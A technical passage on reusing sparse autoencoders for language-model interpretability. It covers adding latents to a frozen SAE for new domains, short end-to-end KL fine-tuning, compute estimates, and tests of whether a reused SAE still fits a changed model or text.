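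The assembled dictionary starts with too many active latents, since every layer contributes some. The team set the sparsity target to match this high number and gradually lowered it over 50,000 training steps. At 4,096 examples per step, the adjustment alone takes about 205 million example presentations. The method therefore still needs a lot of training. It shortened training mainly because single-layer dictionaries train more efficiently on parallel hardware. In the crosscoder the team examined, the directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests most of the borrowed latents were useful.

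### Adding latents to a frozen SAE

As the United Nations debates experiment showed, fine-tuning a whole SAE on specialised text can damage it for general use. In the same work, Koriagin and colleagues tested a way to avoid this. They froze the general SAE and trained a small second one to predict its error,

e = x − x̂,

on text from the new domain. The second SAE reads the original activation x, and its output is added to the first SAE's reconstruction. It has no constant vector in its decoder, so it changes nothing when none of its latents is active.

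Each addition had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens from one domain. The table shows explained variance before and after the addition for the team's own SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B and for a Llama Scope SAE.

| Domain | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian text | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
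| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

On general text, the scores changed by less than 1 percent. With all three additions attached at once, the Qwen SAE still explained 0.770 of the variance on the debates and 0.715 on general text.

Training on the error may matter less than freezing the old latents. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the SAE and trained only those, explained variance on the debates was also 0.774. On general text it fell slightly more (to 0.716 instead of 0.719), and the SAE used 64 latents per token on the debates instead of 61. Full fine-tuning had reached 0.850 on the debates, so freezing the SAE to preserve its general quality makes it fit the specialised text somewhat less well.

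A billion tokens is probably far more than such a small addition needs. The replay results suggest about 1,220 distinct activations per latent, or 1.25 million for 1,024 latents. Matching the average number of occurrences per latent instead gives about 8 million, because only five latents are active at a time. Nobody has tested whether either rule holds for an SAE trained on another's errors. But using fewer tokens could save a lot of compute, because the forward passes account for nearly all of it. For layer 24 of Llama, producing an activation takes about 11 billion operations, running the frozen SAE takes 0.5 billion, and training the addition takes 0.05 billion. A billion tokens would take an H100 about six hours, and 8 million would take about three minutes.

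### A short end-to-end fine-tune

An SAE can reconstruct activations well but still lose details that affect the model's predictions. End-to-end training addresses this by inserting the reconstruction into the model and penalising changes in the model's output. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones.

End-to-end training takes much more compute per token. The model has to run once normally and once with the reconstruction, and then gradients have to pass back from the output to the SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, puts the total at four times the compute of a forward pass. For an SAE in the middle of the model, ordinary training can stop each forward pass halfway, which makes the ratio eightfold. Ordinary training can also use the same activations for several SAEs,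 and with six of them the ratio rises to as much as 48-fold. End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations from different documents, because the model has to process each passage in order.

Karvonen therefore used the ordinary reconstruction loss for most of the training and added the KL penalty only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this last stage is

½(MSE + α·KL), with α = MSE / KL,

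where MSE is the squared reconstruction error. Recomputing α for each batch gives the two terms equal size. Without this, they could differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

The short fine-tune closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in prediction loss between running the model on the SAE's reconstructions and running it on the real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not converged.

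At this much compute per token, even 25 million tokens are not negligible. On Llama at layer 15, they would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 47 minutes on an H100. The forward passes for the other 475 million tokens would take just under two hours.

The fine-tune seems to correct a simple error more than it teaches the SAE new features. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights achieved more than half the improvement. On SAEBench, ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on spurious correlation removal. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. Researchers who want to trace computations through the model have good reason to fine-tune, since a smaller error leaves less of the computation unexplained. Fine-tuning is unlikely to help if the SAE has no latent for the concept they need.

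### When a reused SAE no longer fits

Reusing an SAE also means accepting how it was trained. An SAE trained on the Pile had no single latent for refusals, and the general SAE for Qwen, trained on educational web text, explained less than half the variance on Russian text. The latents also depend on the random seed, so even if ten studies find the same latent in one Gemma Scope SAE, it might not appear in another training run.

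An existing dictionary may also work less well on passages longer than those it was trained on. Llama Scope's training passages were 1,024 tokens long. When He and colleagues tested its dictionaries on documents of 8,192 tokens, the squared error on the last 1,024 tokens was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. The documents also came from a different collection, so length may not explain the whole increase.

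When an SAE fits a model poorly, the number of active latents can rise or fall. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports tests of published Gemma SAEs on pruned models, in which some weights are set to zero. Removing the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights raised the unexplained variance from 0.011 to 0.077 and reduced the active latents from 11.4 to 4.5. Wanda, a more careful pruning method, removed the same share of weights but raised the unexplained variance only to 0.024, with 11.0 latents active. On the Mistral chat model, the poorly fitting SAE used more latents than on the model it was trained on.

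No fixed error threshold works for every SAE. The Gemma 2 2B SAE left 0.267 of the variance unexplained even on the intact model, more than three times the figure for the badly pruned Gemma 3. A researcher should therefore compare each SAE with its own baseline. One way is to run about 100,000 tokens of general text through the original model, the same text through the new model, and the new text through the new model. Comparing the first two runs measures the effect of changing the model, and comparing the last two measures the effect of changing the text. Start markers, formatting tokens and late positions need separate scores because an average can hide failures there. Gemma 3 also needs a score without the dominant direction.

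Good reconstruction scores don't guarantee that an SAE has latents for the features being studied. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. The paper argues that any change in the latents must therefore come from the model. That is correct, but if fine-tuning adds a feature that the dictionary lacks, the latents may barely change, and the feature may appear only as reconstruction error.

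For a concept the researcher can name, a few dozen labelled texts are enough for a rough test of whether an existing SAE captures it. The researcher subtracts the mean activation on texts without the concept from the mean on texts with it, then counts how many latents it takes to reconstruct the resulting direction. If one or two are enough, the SAE is probably good enough for the study. If it takes dozens, the researcher can add latents trained on text that contains the concept, or use a probe instead.
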